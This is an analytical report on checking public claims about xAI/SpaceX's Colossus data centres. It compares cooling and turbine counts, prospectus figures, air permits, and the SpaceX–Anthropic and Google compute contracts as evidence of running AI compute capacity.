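Even a perfect cooling estimate shows only how much computing the site could support. Servers can't run at full power until their cooling works, so builders tend to install the cooling first. In the SemiAnalysis report *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025, with about 200 MW of cooling capacity. Some racks had already arrived, but Epoch AI believes the first cluster came online around 19 October. Anyone who treated the August cooling figure as running compute would have been about two months early.

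Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2's IT power at 239 MW on 13 January 2026, four days before Musk's post. The 350 MW of cooling was nearly 50% higher. If that estimate is right, Musk's claim was about four times the IT power actually running, and the original comparison with cooling capacity understated the gap.

A cooling estimate is therefore better as a rough upper limit on running compute than as a measurement of it. The estimate can't rule out that xAI had installed more chips than it could run at full power, since chips can sit idle or run below their maximum.

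### SpaceX's own figures

In the amended prospectus it filed on 1 June 2026, SpaceX describes two clusters that it had brought online at Colossus 2 and a further phase that it still expected. The cluster figures are on page 78 of that version, while Epoch AI cites page 76 of the S-1. The table compares SpaceX's figures with Epoch AI's dated estimates.

| Stage | SpaceX: chips and "compute power" | Running total | Total × 1.14 | Epoch AI: IT power and date |
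|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s, about 210 MW | 210 MW | 239 MW | 239 MW, 19 October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s, 220 MW | 430 MW | 490 MW | 490 MW, 6 April 2026 |
| Next phase, expected | At least 220,000 GB300s, over 400 MW | Over 830 MW | Over 946 MW | 946 MW, 15 June 2026 |

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days and the second in 64 days, but it gives no start dates. If the 64 days began on 19 October, the second cluster would have been online by 22 December, before Musk's post. Epoch AI instead links the second cluster to a satellite image from 6 April. The cooling estimate of 350 MW doesn't settle this, because it lies between the 239 MW for one cluster and the 490 MW for two.

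Musk's claim was too high whether he meant IT power or facility power. If he meant IT power, a gigawatt was too high by a factor of 4.2 with only the first cluster running, or 2.0 with both. If he meant facility power, both clusters would have needed about 686 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, so the claim was still too high by a factor of about 1.5. The chip counts don't support the claim either. Even with the expansion SpaceX still expected in June, the stated minimums add up to 440,000 chips, well below the 550,000 in the press reports.

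SpaceX also says that Colossus 2 and the original Colossus, a separate data centre in Memphis, "collectively" provide about 1.0 GW of compute power. More than four months after Musk credited Colossus 2 alone with a gigawatt, SpaceX claimed that much only for the two sites together. Even this total is hard to reproduce. Epoch AI puts the original Colossus at 340 MW of IT power, or about 300 MW for its servers alone. Adding the 430 MW from the two new clusters to the server figure gives about 730 MW. The difference may be because part of the next phase was already running, or because SpaceX included other equipment in its total.

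xAI had made a related claim in January. According to DonanımHaber's *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı*, it said that the two sites together had more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures give 554,000 with one cluster running at Colossus 2 and 832,000 with two. The claim could still be true by another definition, since the number of H100-equivalents depends on the number format used to compare the chips.

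SpaceX's accounts provide a rough check that doesn't depend on cooling equipment. Its AI division, which includes xAI and the social network X, had capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the division's entire spending would have bought about 335 MW. Leased chips might not appear in the total, and some of the money presumably went to other projects, so the comparison can't distinguish between one cluster and two. But the spending is hard to reconcile with a full gigawatt at Colossus 2 in January, unless xAI leased most of the equipment.

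### What counts as a processor

SpaceX gives its chip counts in "processors" but doesn't define the word in its glossary. A GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, so 110,000 GB200 processors could mean 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs.

SpaceX must be counting single GPUs rather than superchips, unless its power figure is badly wrong. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives about 1.9 kW per processor. A standard GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If each processor is a GPU, the rack would use about 137 kW, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure. If each is a superchip, the rack would hold 36 of them and use only about 69 kW, which is too little.

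The report by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues supports the same reading, since they judged 200 MW of cooling to be enough for roughly 110,000 GPUs. The 440,000 processors amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if they are single GPUs, but would amount to 2.2 million if they were superchips, even though the stated megawatts would be the same.

The meaning of "compute power" is less clear. Epoch AI takes it to mean the power of the GPU servers, so it multiplies by 1.14 to include network switches and other IT equipment. But SpaceX's glossary defines "compute" as infrastructure that includes networking, storage and power systems. If "compute power" already covers all the IT equipment, Epoch AI has counted the switches and other equipment twice, and the June total should be 830 MW instead of 946 MW. The rack figure fits both readings, because the servers would use more than 100 kW per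 rack either way.

### Why the later agreement is weaker than it looks

The last two columns of the table match exactly because Epoch AI used SpaceX's figures to calculate its own. For the third stage, the calculation is:

830 MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

Epoch AI discloses that it relied on the prospectus. That fits its usual preference for chip counts over cooling estimates, but the resulting figures can't be used to confirm the prospectus. If SpaceX had overstated its chip count by 20%, Epoch AI's figures would also be 20% too high and would still match the prospectus.

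The same problem affects anyone who uses the current database to check Musk's January post. The database's 239 MW figure for that month now comes from SpaceX's later filing, so the check mainly compares two statements from Musk's companies. It is still useful because xAI's owner had little reason to understate its capacity to investors, but the independent evidence from January is the original estimate of 350 MW.

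Two separate checks remain for June 2026, both by Epoch AI. It calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and that the gas turbines supplying the site could support about 900 MW. The cooling estimate has an 80% range of roughly 610 to 1,190 MW, which includes both 830 MW and 946 MW, so it can't show what SpaceX meant by "compute power". But the estimate is about two standard deviations above 490 MW, which is fairly good evidence that the site had grown well beyond what its first two clusters needed. The turbine figure supports the same conclusion, and Cleanview separately counted about 1.3 GW of turbines by mid-May. Epoch AI's analysts published both checks alongside SpaceX's figures, so the checks weren't blind, and people who know the expected answer may resolve doubtful cases in its favour.

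Neither check shows that the chips were running. On 1 June, SpaceX was still expecting the next phase. Epoch AI treated it as complete by 15 June, largely because there was enough cooling and power to support it. Inferring running chips from cooling capacity in the same way would have been misleading in January. If cooling exceeded running IT power by the same proportion in June as in January, 850 MW of cooling would correspond to only about 580 MW of running IT power. Anthropic's contract to use Colossus 2 from June suggests that SpaceX expected at least some of the chips to be ready, but it doesn't show how many were.

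The first cluster has more independent support. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published estimates of 200 MW and 110,000 GPUs in September 2025, more than eight months before the amended filing. SpaceX later reported 210 MW and the same number of chips. The earlier estimates could have turned out wrong, so this match is more informative than the exact match with Epoch AI's revised figures. The match would be weaker evidence if SemiAnalysis had already learned the chip count from xAI or its suppliers.

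In January, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in May. Its revised figures put facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4, at about 690 MW on 6 April and about 1,320 MW on 15 June, so it would have passed 1 GW between those dates. This is consistent with the forecast if Epoch AI meant facility power. If it meant IT power, the site was still slightly below 1 GW in mid-June. The June figure also depends on SpaceX's expected expansion being online, so it only partly tests the forecast.

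### How much weight a prospectus can bear

A prospectus is better evidence than a post on X because false statements in it can be costly. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters over a materially false statement in a registration statement that has taken effect. The risk of a lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to check the wording, and may explain why SpaceX wrote "gigawatt-scale" and gave a combined figure for two sites.

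But legal liability doesn't mean the chip counts and megawatts were audited. They appear in management's description of the business, whereas SpaceX's auditors examine its annual financial statements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't verify the figures either. On the cover, SpaceX states that the commission has not passed judgment on the prospectus's "adequacy or accuracy", and that the information in this preliminary version may change.

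The statements also differ in strength. SpaceX presents the first two clusters as accomplished facts, which investors could challenge if they were false when the registration took effect. It introduces the third phase with "We expect", and elsewhere warns investors not to rely unduly on such statements. If the third phase falls short, the statement about it was not necessarily false. The filing therefore supports Epoch AI's 490 MW figure more firmly than its 946 MW figure, even though both come from the same page.

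A lawsuit could make telemetry public, but SpaceX's bylaws make this less likely. They require shareholders to bring disputes, including those under federal securities law, in a Texas business court. If another court with jurisdiction makes a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration. Shareholders can't bring class actions. SpaceX warns that for small claims the added costs could exceed what a shareholder might recover, so few investors would sue over whether a cluster had 110,000 chips or 90,000.

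### The next gigawatt

Musk's January post also promised 1.5 GW by April 2026. Epoch AI now projects 1,531 MW of IT power for February 2027, about ten months after Musk's date, if he meant IT power. It expects 1,390 MW of that to have permanent cooling and the rest to need mobile coolers. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the pace. Its article *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) describes Colossus 2 as adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year.

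On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that workers were connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid, which would add almost 1 GW of power. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility had not confirmed the amount, the date or the line, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Even a confirmed gigawatt of new supply wouldn't show that SpaceX had added a gigawatt of chips, because the company could use grid power to replace its gas turbines.

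## Gas turbines in Memphis and New Jersey: when permits trail equipment

SpaceX's gas turbines are a useful test of record lag, the delay between a change at a site and its appearance in a public record. Air permits should have no lag, since a company normally needs one before it installs large generators. But at xAI's two data centres in Memphis and at a third company's site in Vineland, New Jersey, the generators were in place before the permits.

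Permits matter most when a site generates its own electricity, because the permit file may then be the only official record of how much it can get. In all three cases, outsiders could compare that file with photographs, thermal images or regulators' emails, but not with the companies' telemetry.

### Colossus 1: 35 turbines before the first permit

xAI began operating the original Colossus in June 2024. A letter that August to the county health department, *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), lists four turbines of 16 MW each and at least 14 smaller ones of 2.5 MW, about 100 MW in all. According to the letter, xAI had apparently not applied for a permit for any of them.

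By April 2025 the site had 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The law centre, which represents opponents of the turbines, relied on aerial photographs. xAI's permit application was still pending and covered fewer turbines.

The health department granted a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), so the permit understated the equipment on site by at least nine turbines. By 19 October the Federation of American Scientists could see only 12, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* still gives 12 for May 2026. The permit then overstated the equipment by three turbines, or about 50 MW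 at 16.5 MW each.

The permit application was still pending in April 2025, so all 35 turbines lacked a permit that spring, not just the 20 above the later limit of 15. Some accounts get this order of events wrong. The Federation dates permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024, and Cleanview also treats the permit for 15 as older than the fleet of 35.

The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, announced that opponents had appealed against the permit on 16 July 2025. The permit expires on 2 January 2027, according to Hoodline's *Memphis Health Department Approves xAI's Gas Turbine Project Amid Environmental Concerns* (2025). Hoodline is a weak source because it uses AI to help write its articles.

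xAI was removing temporary turbines as grid power arrived and planned to keep the rest as backup, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. On-site generating capacity fell from 422 MW to 198 MW, but Cleanview believes the site also has 300 MW from the grid. An analyst who used turbines as a proxy for computing would have mistaken a change in electricity supply for a large cut in computing.

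### Southaven: 27, 59 or 69 turbines

Colossus 2 gets its electricity from the site of an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI began installing turbines there on 1 August 2025, according to a legal notice from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that also represents the NAACP.

xAI acknowledged running 27 turbines without permits as of January 2026. In July, Reuters reported that the company had installed 59 for Colossus 2, of which 57 were in Southaven and two were at a location that Reuters could not determine. The number came from emails between state regulators and xAI's environmental consultants, which Reuters obtained through a public records request.

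Other counts appeared in between. The table's May figures come from Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, Gizmodo and Cleanview, and its last figure comes from Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

| Date in 2026 | Turbines at Southaven | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | xAI |
| May | 33 | The NAACP's lawyers |
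| May | 46 | Mississippi regulators |
| 13 May | About 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| July (publication date) | 57 | Emails between regulators and xAI's consultants |
| July | 69 | Mississippi regulators |

The gap between 27 and 59 turbines seems to come from an outdated record rather than a false claim. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, separately obtained emails that also listed 27 turbines at the start of the year, and xAI added more in the spring. But anyone still using xAI's January number in July would have missed more than half of the turbines.

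Cleanview's satellite count came about two months before the Reuters story. It is also more independent of xAI than the emails, because the regulators were corresponding with consultants xAI had hired. Both totals are 59, but Cleanview counted all of its turbines at Southaven and Reuters included two elsewhere. Their Southaven counts therefore differ by two, which is a small difference for a count from satellite images.

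The number of turbines also understates how fast the plant grew, because the newer machines were larger. Earthjustice gives 495 MW for the first 27, an average of 18 MW each. Gaffney gives about 1,775 MW for the 69 in July, an average of 26 MW each. The count rose by a factor of 2.6 while capacity rose by a factor of 3.6. Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW for mid-May, which implies that the last ten turbines averaged almost 48 MW. Either those machines were very large or the estimate was too low.

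In March 2026, Mississippi issued an air permit for Southaven that covered 41 permanent turbines rather than the temporary ones. The permanent turbines would have a total capacity of roughly 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. An analyst who took the permit as a record of working equipment would have got a total close to Cleanview's 1.3 GW only by coincidence. Adding the permit to the satellite count would have given 2.5 GW, which is wrong even as a forecast, because the permanent turbines are meant to replace the temporary ones.

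The replacement has been slow. In July 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). In October, Mississippi Today reported that regulators had let some of them run for five extra months because the permanent units were late (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). In November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). That decision strengthened the permit legally but did not show how many of the turbines existed.

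### The argument that the turbines are mobile

xAI and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality argue that the temporary turbines need no air permit because they sit on trailers and will stay for less than a year. Officials in Memphis made a similar argument about Colossus 1. According to Fortune (2025), they cited an exemption of up to 364 days, while a lawyer for the opponents replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway.

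The opponents say federal law treats the Southaven turbines as stationary because they can't move under their own power. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed legal thresholds. It later told Reuters that it was considering more flexible rules for portable units.

On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's argument, held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, and allowed the NAACP's lawsuit to continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She was ruling on whether to dismiss the case, so she did not find xAI liable, and she had not yet decided whether to order the turbines to stop. Arnold & Porter expects the legal questions to go to appeal (*Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss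 Citizen Suits*, 2026).

Under Mississippi's reading of the law, a turbine could legally run for 12 months without a permit, or 17 months with the recent extension. Even if the courts reject that reading, the turbines will have run without a permit in the meantime. The lack of a permit is therefore very weak evidence that a site has no generators.

### Vineland: a file full of the wrong engines

DataOne is building a 300 MW data centre in Vineland, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. Its customer is Nebius, an AI infrastructure company that has agreed to supply computing to Microsoft. *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (Simon, 2026) reports that a thermal drone survey in August 2026 found at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. New Jersey's environment department told Simon that it had issued no permit for any generators at the site and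 had no application under review.

Each generator has a rated output of 1,982 kW, according to CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine*. All 62 could produce about 123 MW, and the 45 that were running could produce about 89 MW.

DataOne had applied for a permit to install 32 gas engines and six diesel generators, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center accused of operating natural gas generators without permit*. It withdrew the application for the engines in May 2026 and now plans to use fuel cells. Anyone who checked the permit file in April would have found the 32 engines, which DataOne never installed, but not the natural gas generators that were probably already running.

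It is unclear exactly when those generators started. Maintenance logs suggest DataOne switched on the first in October 2025, but state inspectors did not see any in December. Some residents said satellite images showed "some type of unit" in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine*. A data company's thermal footage from late June appears to show 25 running, and inspectors first saw the generators on 29 July. If the logs are right, the December inspectors may have overlooked a few early units, or those units may have been out of view.

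New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million on 22 September and ordered it to get permits for its generators or stop running them. The state gave the company 45 days to comply and let the generators run in the meantime, according to *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026). DataOne disputes the finding but says it will apply for permits. In WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million*, the company calls the generators a temporary measure until its fuel cells work.

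Permits can understate what is running now, because companies install equipment before they have approval or under a claimed exemption. They can also overstate what will run later, because companies change their plans or build late. A permit is good evidence of what a company intended when it applied, but an analyst needs a recent image to find out what it has built since.

### What thermal images add

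An ordinary photograph can show how many generators a site has, but usually not how many are running. At Colossus 1, local officials said that xAI was operating only 15 of its 35 turbines, but thermal images showed heat from nearly all of them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). Willison (2025) cites a Guardian report that puts the number at 33. Both accounts may come from the same set of images, but one set was enough to contradict the officials.

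Thermal images from late January 2026 showed 15 of the 27 turbines at Southaven running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since November, which is consistent with a few being idle at any one time.

Hot exhaust doesn't show how much power a turbine is producing, but the likely range is fairly narrow. The EPA says that operators typically run gas turbines at 80% of capacity or more because they are inefficient at lower loads. At the fleet's average size of about 18 MW, 15 turbines would have produced roughly 220 to 275 MW. That is about half of the 495 MW installed, and it fits Epoch AI's estimate of 239 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 that month much better than the installed capacity does. The comparison is approximate because the 15 running turbines may not have been of average size.

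A thermal survey also captures only a single moment and can be hard to arrange. In *Inside the reporting*, Gillies interviewed Simon about the Southaven flight. Trees blocked the view from the ground, and airspace limits kept the drone too low to see over them from a nearby park, so he flew from a neighbour's garden. A winter storm had delayed him by about a week. He showed the images to three experts before reporting that at least 15 turbines were running.

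### Why generating capacity exceeds load

Operators of off-grid sites install more generators than they need at any one time because they can't draw on the grid when a turbine fails or needs maintenance. They may also install turbines early for buildings still under construction, or keep some as backup after the site connects to the grid, as xAI planned to do at Colossus 1.

Turbines also produce less than their rated power in hot weather. Manufacturers usually rate them for air at 15°C, and hotter air is thinner, which reduces the output. This reduction, called derating, is largest on summer afternoons, when a data centre's cooling system needs the most electricity.

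Suppose that heat reduces the output of Southaven's 1,775 MW by 15%, and that xAI holds a tenth of the remainder in reserve:

1,775 MW × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 1,358 MW

At a peak PUE of 1.4, this would support about 970 MW of IT power, compared with about 1,270 MW if every turbine ran at its rated output. The two reductions are only illustrative, but they show why the total capacity on a list of turbines is better used as an upper limit than as an estimate of load.

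### How late the main records are

Like air permits, the US Energy Information Administration's public inventory of power plant generators has gaps. Its survey covers plants with a grid connection, so it may miss the off-grid plants that are hardest to track in other ways.

| US record | Usual timing | Problem for a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Before installation, in principle | About a year late at Colossus 1; still missing at Vineland some 11 months after the first generator apparently started |
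| Building and occupancy permits | Each city or county has its own schedule | Builders may start early, and permission to occupy a building doesn't show that its chips work |
| Federal generator inventory | A month or two after the month covered; the final annual data take about nine months after the end of the year | May omit off-grid generators |
| Grid connection queue | Varies by utility and grid operator | Includes projects that nobody will build, while many customers' requests are confidential |

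In Vineland, DataOne also began work for a gas tank and fuel cells without building permits, so the city issued stop-work notices in August 2026.

Connection queues list requests for grid power, and their totals can greatly overstate future demand. A developer who wants to build one 300 MW data centre may ask three utilities for power and choose whichever can deliver it first. The three queues would then total 900 MW for a 300 MW project. A developer may also make a speculative request, before finding a tenant or financing, because a place in the queue makes a site easier to sell. Outsiders can't easily remove the duplicates if the utilities don't name their customers.

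A request for grid power is stronger evidence once the utility starts building for it. In May 2025 the Memphis utility reported that xAI had requested another 150 MW for Colossus 1 and that a substation to supply it was under construction. The Federation of American Scientists saw the substation in an October image. For Colossus 2, the utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request. A year later, Colossus 2 still had no grid power, and the turbines at Southaven could generate more than 1.1 GW.

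A law that New Jersey's governor signed in August 2026 requires every data centre in the state to report its electricity use every six months, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*. These reports should be a better guide to running capacity than any permit, although the companies will supply the figures themselves. Six months is also a long time at this pace of construction. The turbine count at Southaven rose from 27 to 69 between January and July 2026.

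## The SpaceX and Anthropic agreement: what a lease reveals

A contract can show who has the right to use what a permit shows a company wanted to build. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Although the two companies compete in AI, SpaceX's prospectus made the main terms public. All the public figures come from the two companies, news reports or other people's calculations, and nobody has publicly compared them with telemetry.

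### How a private contract became public

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May. The fee appeared two weeks later in SpaceX's first public prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the capacity. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly fee to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

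The passage didn't give the number of chips, but SpaceX added it in its amended prospectus of 1 June, which lists about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across the two sites. The amended prospectus also said that the right to terminate on 90 days' notice applied only after an initial three months. Musk had just called the deal a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. *SpaceX*, from the investment newsletter Robonomics, interprets the amended wording as a guarantee of 180 days in total.

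The termination clause greatly affects how strong the contract is as evidence. Bloomberg put the full term at nearly $45 billion. If the 180 days began in early May, they covered two months at the reduced fee and four at the full fee, so the guaranteed payments were between $5 billion and $7.5 billion, at most a sixth of the total.

Anthropic, the customer, described the arrangement in its own prospectus, filed in October after the companies had signed further agreements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. An earlier draft put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story from late September.

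SpaceX's accounts for July to September provide a partial check on the payments. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of revenue, and that Bloomberg, citing one person, identified it as Anthropic. Total revenue was $14.6 billion, so Customer B's share was about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month, which is about a third more than the original fee. The later agreements may explain the difference if they had already added capacity. Revenue is better evidence of delivery than a contract total because SpaceX should record it only as it provides the service. However, auditors only review quarterly accounts, which is less thorough than an audit.

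### Building leases, chip leases and cloud contracts

Musk called the deal a lease, but SpaceX called the documents "Cloud Services Agreements" in its filing. Contracts for computing come in three main forms, and each is evidence of something different.

- In a building lease, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. The lease is evidence of power capacity at a known place, but the building may be empty. Anthropic is moving towards this model with a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the property, electricity and operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
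- In a chip lease, the customer gets the use of particular machines for a fixed period. The contract is good evidence of the number and type of chips, but may not say where they will be. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom.
- In a cloud service contract, the supplier runs the machines and sells access to them. The supplier may be free to move the customer to other machines, so the contract need not identify a site.

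Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset, whatever the contract is called. All of Colossus 1 looks like an identified asset, but an unspecified share of Colossus 2 may not be. SpaceX says it can reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed. The right accounting treatment depends on how much control SpaceX keeps, and an outsider can't work that out from the published summary.

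### 300 MW or 340 MW at Colossus 1

Anthropic's announcement put Colossus 1 at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 MW of IT power, 13% above Anthropic's minimum. Earlier reports listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 of the newer B200s. That makes 230,000 GPUs, 5% above Anthropic's minimum. Both figures are consistent with the announcement, which gave only lower limits.

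Epoch AI presumes that the 300 MW is IT power, and the chip count supports this. If it were facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 214 MW for IT equipment, or about 0.97 kW per chip, which is less than the roughly 1.27 kW needed for an H100 and its share of the server. The remaining gap between the 300 MW and Epoch AI's 340 MW may be partly due to different definitions of IT equipment, since servers alone account for only about 300 MW of Epoch AI's figure.

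The two figures are less independent than they look. Epoch AI's timeline adds 139 MW for every 100,000 H100-generation chips and 62 MW for the 30,000 B200s, which suggests that Epoch multiplied chip counts by a standard power per chip. It took the mix of chips from a post by Musk. Anthropic probably got its number from SpaceX too, so the comparison is mostly between two statements from Musk's companies.

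Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. It assumes that Anthropic had started using them by 1 June, because the announcement promised access within May. A satellite image from 15 June shows no major change since February, apart from some solar panels. One of the world's largest AI sites had apparently switched from running one company's models to running a competitor's, and the contract was the main public evidence of the switch.

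Images can also show changes that a contract for the whole site would not record. Between September and November 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 to 268 MW because builders were replacing the cooling equipment and had not yet connected a new substation.

### A cost figure that disappeared

On 30 March 2026, SpaceX submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to regulators. The draft gave data centre construction costs of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, compared with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. PitchBook, a financial data company, noticed that the public filing omitted this figure. The June version says only that the costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

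Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, which carries PitchBook's analysis, combines the $2.7 million with Anthropic's fee and concludes that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That conclusion is almost certainly wrong, because construction costs normally exclude the chips. Epoch AI puts the full capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. The $2.7 million is about 7% of that per-megawatt cost.

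A fairer calculation includes the chips. If Anthropic rents all 340 MW of Colossus 1 and about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2, which would need about 206 MW, the equipment and buildings would cost roughly $20.7 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The original fee would take about 17 months to cover that, not counting SpaceX's spending on electricity and staff.

The deleted number deserves less weight than one that stayed in the filing, because investors can't sue over a figure that SpaceX removed before the registration took effect. The deletion doesn't show that the number was false, though. SpaceX may have decided that it revealed too much, or its lawyers may have disliked the comparison.

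SpaceX put the two sites' combined compute power at 0.7 GW in its March draft and about 1.0 GW in its June filing. The March total fits the roughly 730 MW for Colossus 1's servers and the first two clusters at Colossus 2, so the extra 0.3 GW in June was probably part of the next phase, at least by SpaceX's own count.

### Does the price reveal the number of chips?

Analysts who know a contract's price but not its size may try to divide the total by a market price per chip. SpaceX's agreement with Google makes it possible to test this. SpaceX disclosed the agreement on 5 June in a free writing prospectus, a supplement to the main one, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. In the wording that Robonomics quotes from the filing, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with CPUs, memory and related components.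 An average month has 730 hours, so the price is:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per chip-hour

Fortune (2026) compares the two contracts. Anthropic gets almost three times as many chips for about a third more money. The table shows how many chips an analyst would have inferred from Anthropic's $1.25 billion at different prices. The two list prices, which are for Nvidia's GB200s, come from Robonomics.

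| Assumed price per chip-hour | Where the price comes from | Chips inferred | Error against 325,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.50 | Google's contract | 149,000 | 54% too low |
| $10.50 | CoreWeave's list price | 163,000 | 50% too low |
| $9.08 | List price cited by Spheron, a cloud provider | 189,000 | 42% too low |
| $5.00 | Robonomics' estimate for Anthropic's contract | 342,000 | 5% too high |

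The $5 price gives the right chip count only because Robonomics calculated it from the 325,000 chips. List prices are a fairer test, since between 20 May and 1 June the public knew Anthropic's fee but not the total number of chips. An analyst who estimated that number from list prices would have been wrong by a factor of almost two, though Anthropic's earlier announcement of more than 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 alone was a warning sign.

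The type of chip explains much of the price gap. Most of Anthropic's chips are H100s and H200s, while Google's are probably GB200s or GB300s, which are about two and a half times as fast. Anthropic's share comes to about 516,000 H100-equivalents if its 95,000 chips at Colossus 2 are of the newer kind, and Google's comes to about 278,000. On those figures, Anthropic pays about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour and Google about $4.50, which narrows the gap from a factor of 2.2 to 1.4. But an analyst needs to know the chip types to make this correction, and the wording that Robonomics quotes from Google's contract includes neither the chip model nor the site.

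Several things could explain the rest of the difference. According to The Next Web, Google called its purchase bridge capacity for a surge in demand from business customers, and a buyer in a hurry may pay more. The contracts also have different start dates and may include different amounts of storage and networking. Google reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, so the two may not have negotiated as unrelated companies would.

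Unit errors are also easy to make. Robonomics estimates that a $150 million monthly contract with Reflection AI, a US company that develops open models, buys 140 to 250 MW. It seems to have divided the contract's $6.3 billion total over three and a half years by an annual price per gigawatt. Dividing the annual fee of $1.8 billion by the same prices gives only about 41 to 72 MW.

A lease payment can show how many chips are being leased when the contract fixes the price per chip. If SpaceX failed to deliver all of Google's chips by 30 September 2026, Google could terminate after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips "with a corresponding pro-rata reduction in the monthly fees", according to the filing quoted by Virginia Business. The fee works out to about $8,400 per chip a month, so a later monthly payment of $836 million would mean Google had accepted about 100,000 chips. Anthropic's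 newer total of $3.1 billion a month has no such fixed price per chip. It could cover about 370,000 chips at Google's price or more than 800,000 at the average price in Anthropic's first agreements.

### What accounts show and what companies can redact

Under US accounting rules, a company that signs a significant lease for something it can't use yet describes the commitment in a note to its accounts. It adds the lease to its balance sheet at lease commencement, when the landlord makes the asset available. An analyst can track both amounts from quarter to quarter to estimate how much leased capacity landlords have handed over.

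The balance sheet shows the present value of the lease payments, which is lower than their sum. A lease that costs $10 billion in equal payments over 15 years would appear as about $6.9 billion at a discount rate of 5%. Someone who expected the full $10 billion could wrongly conclude that the landlord had delivered less than 70% of the capacity.

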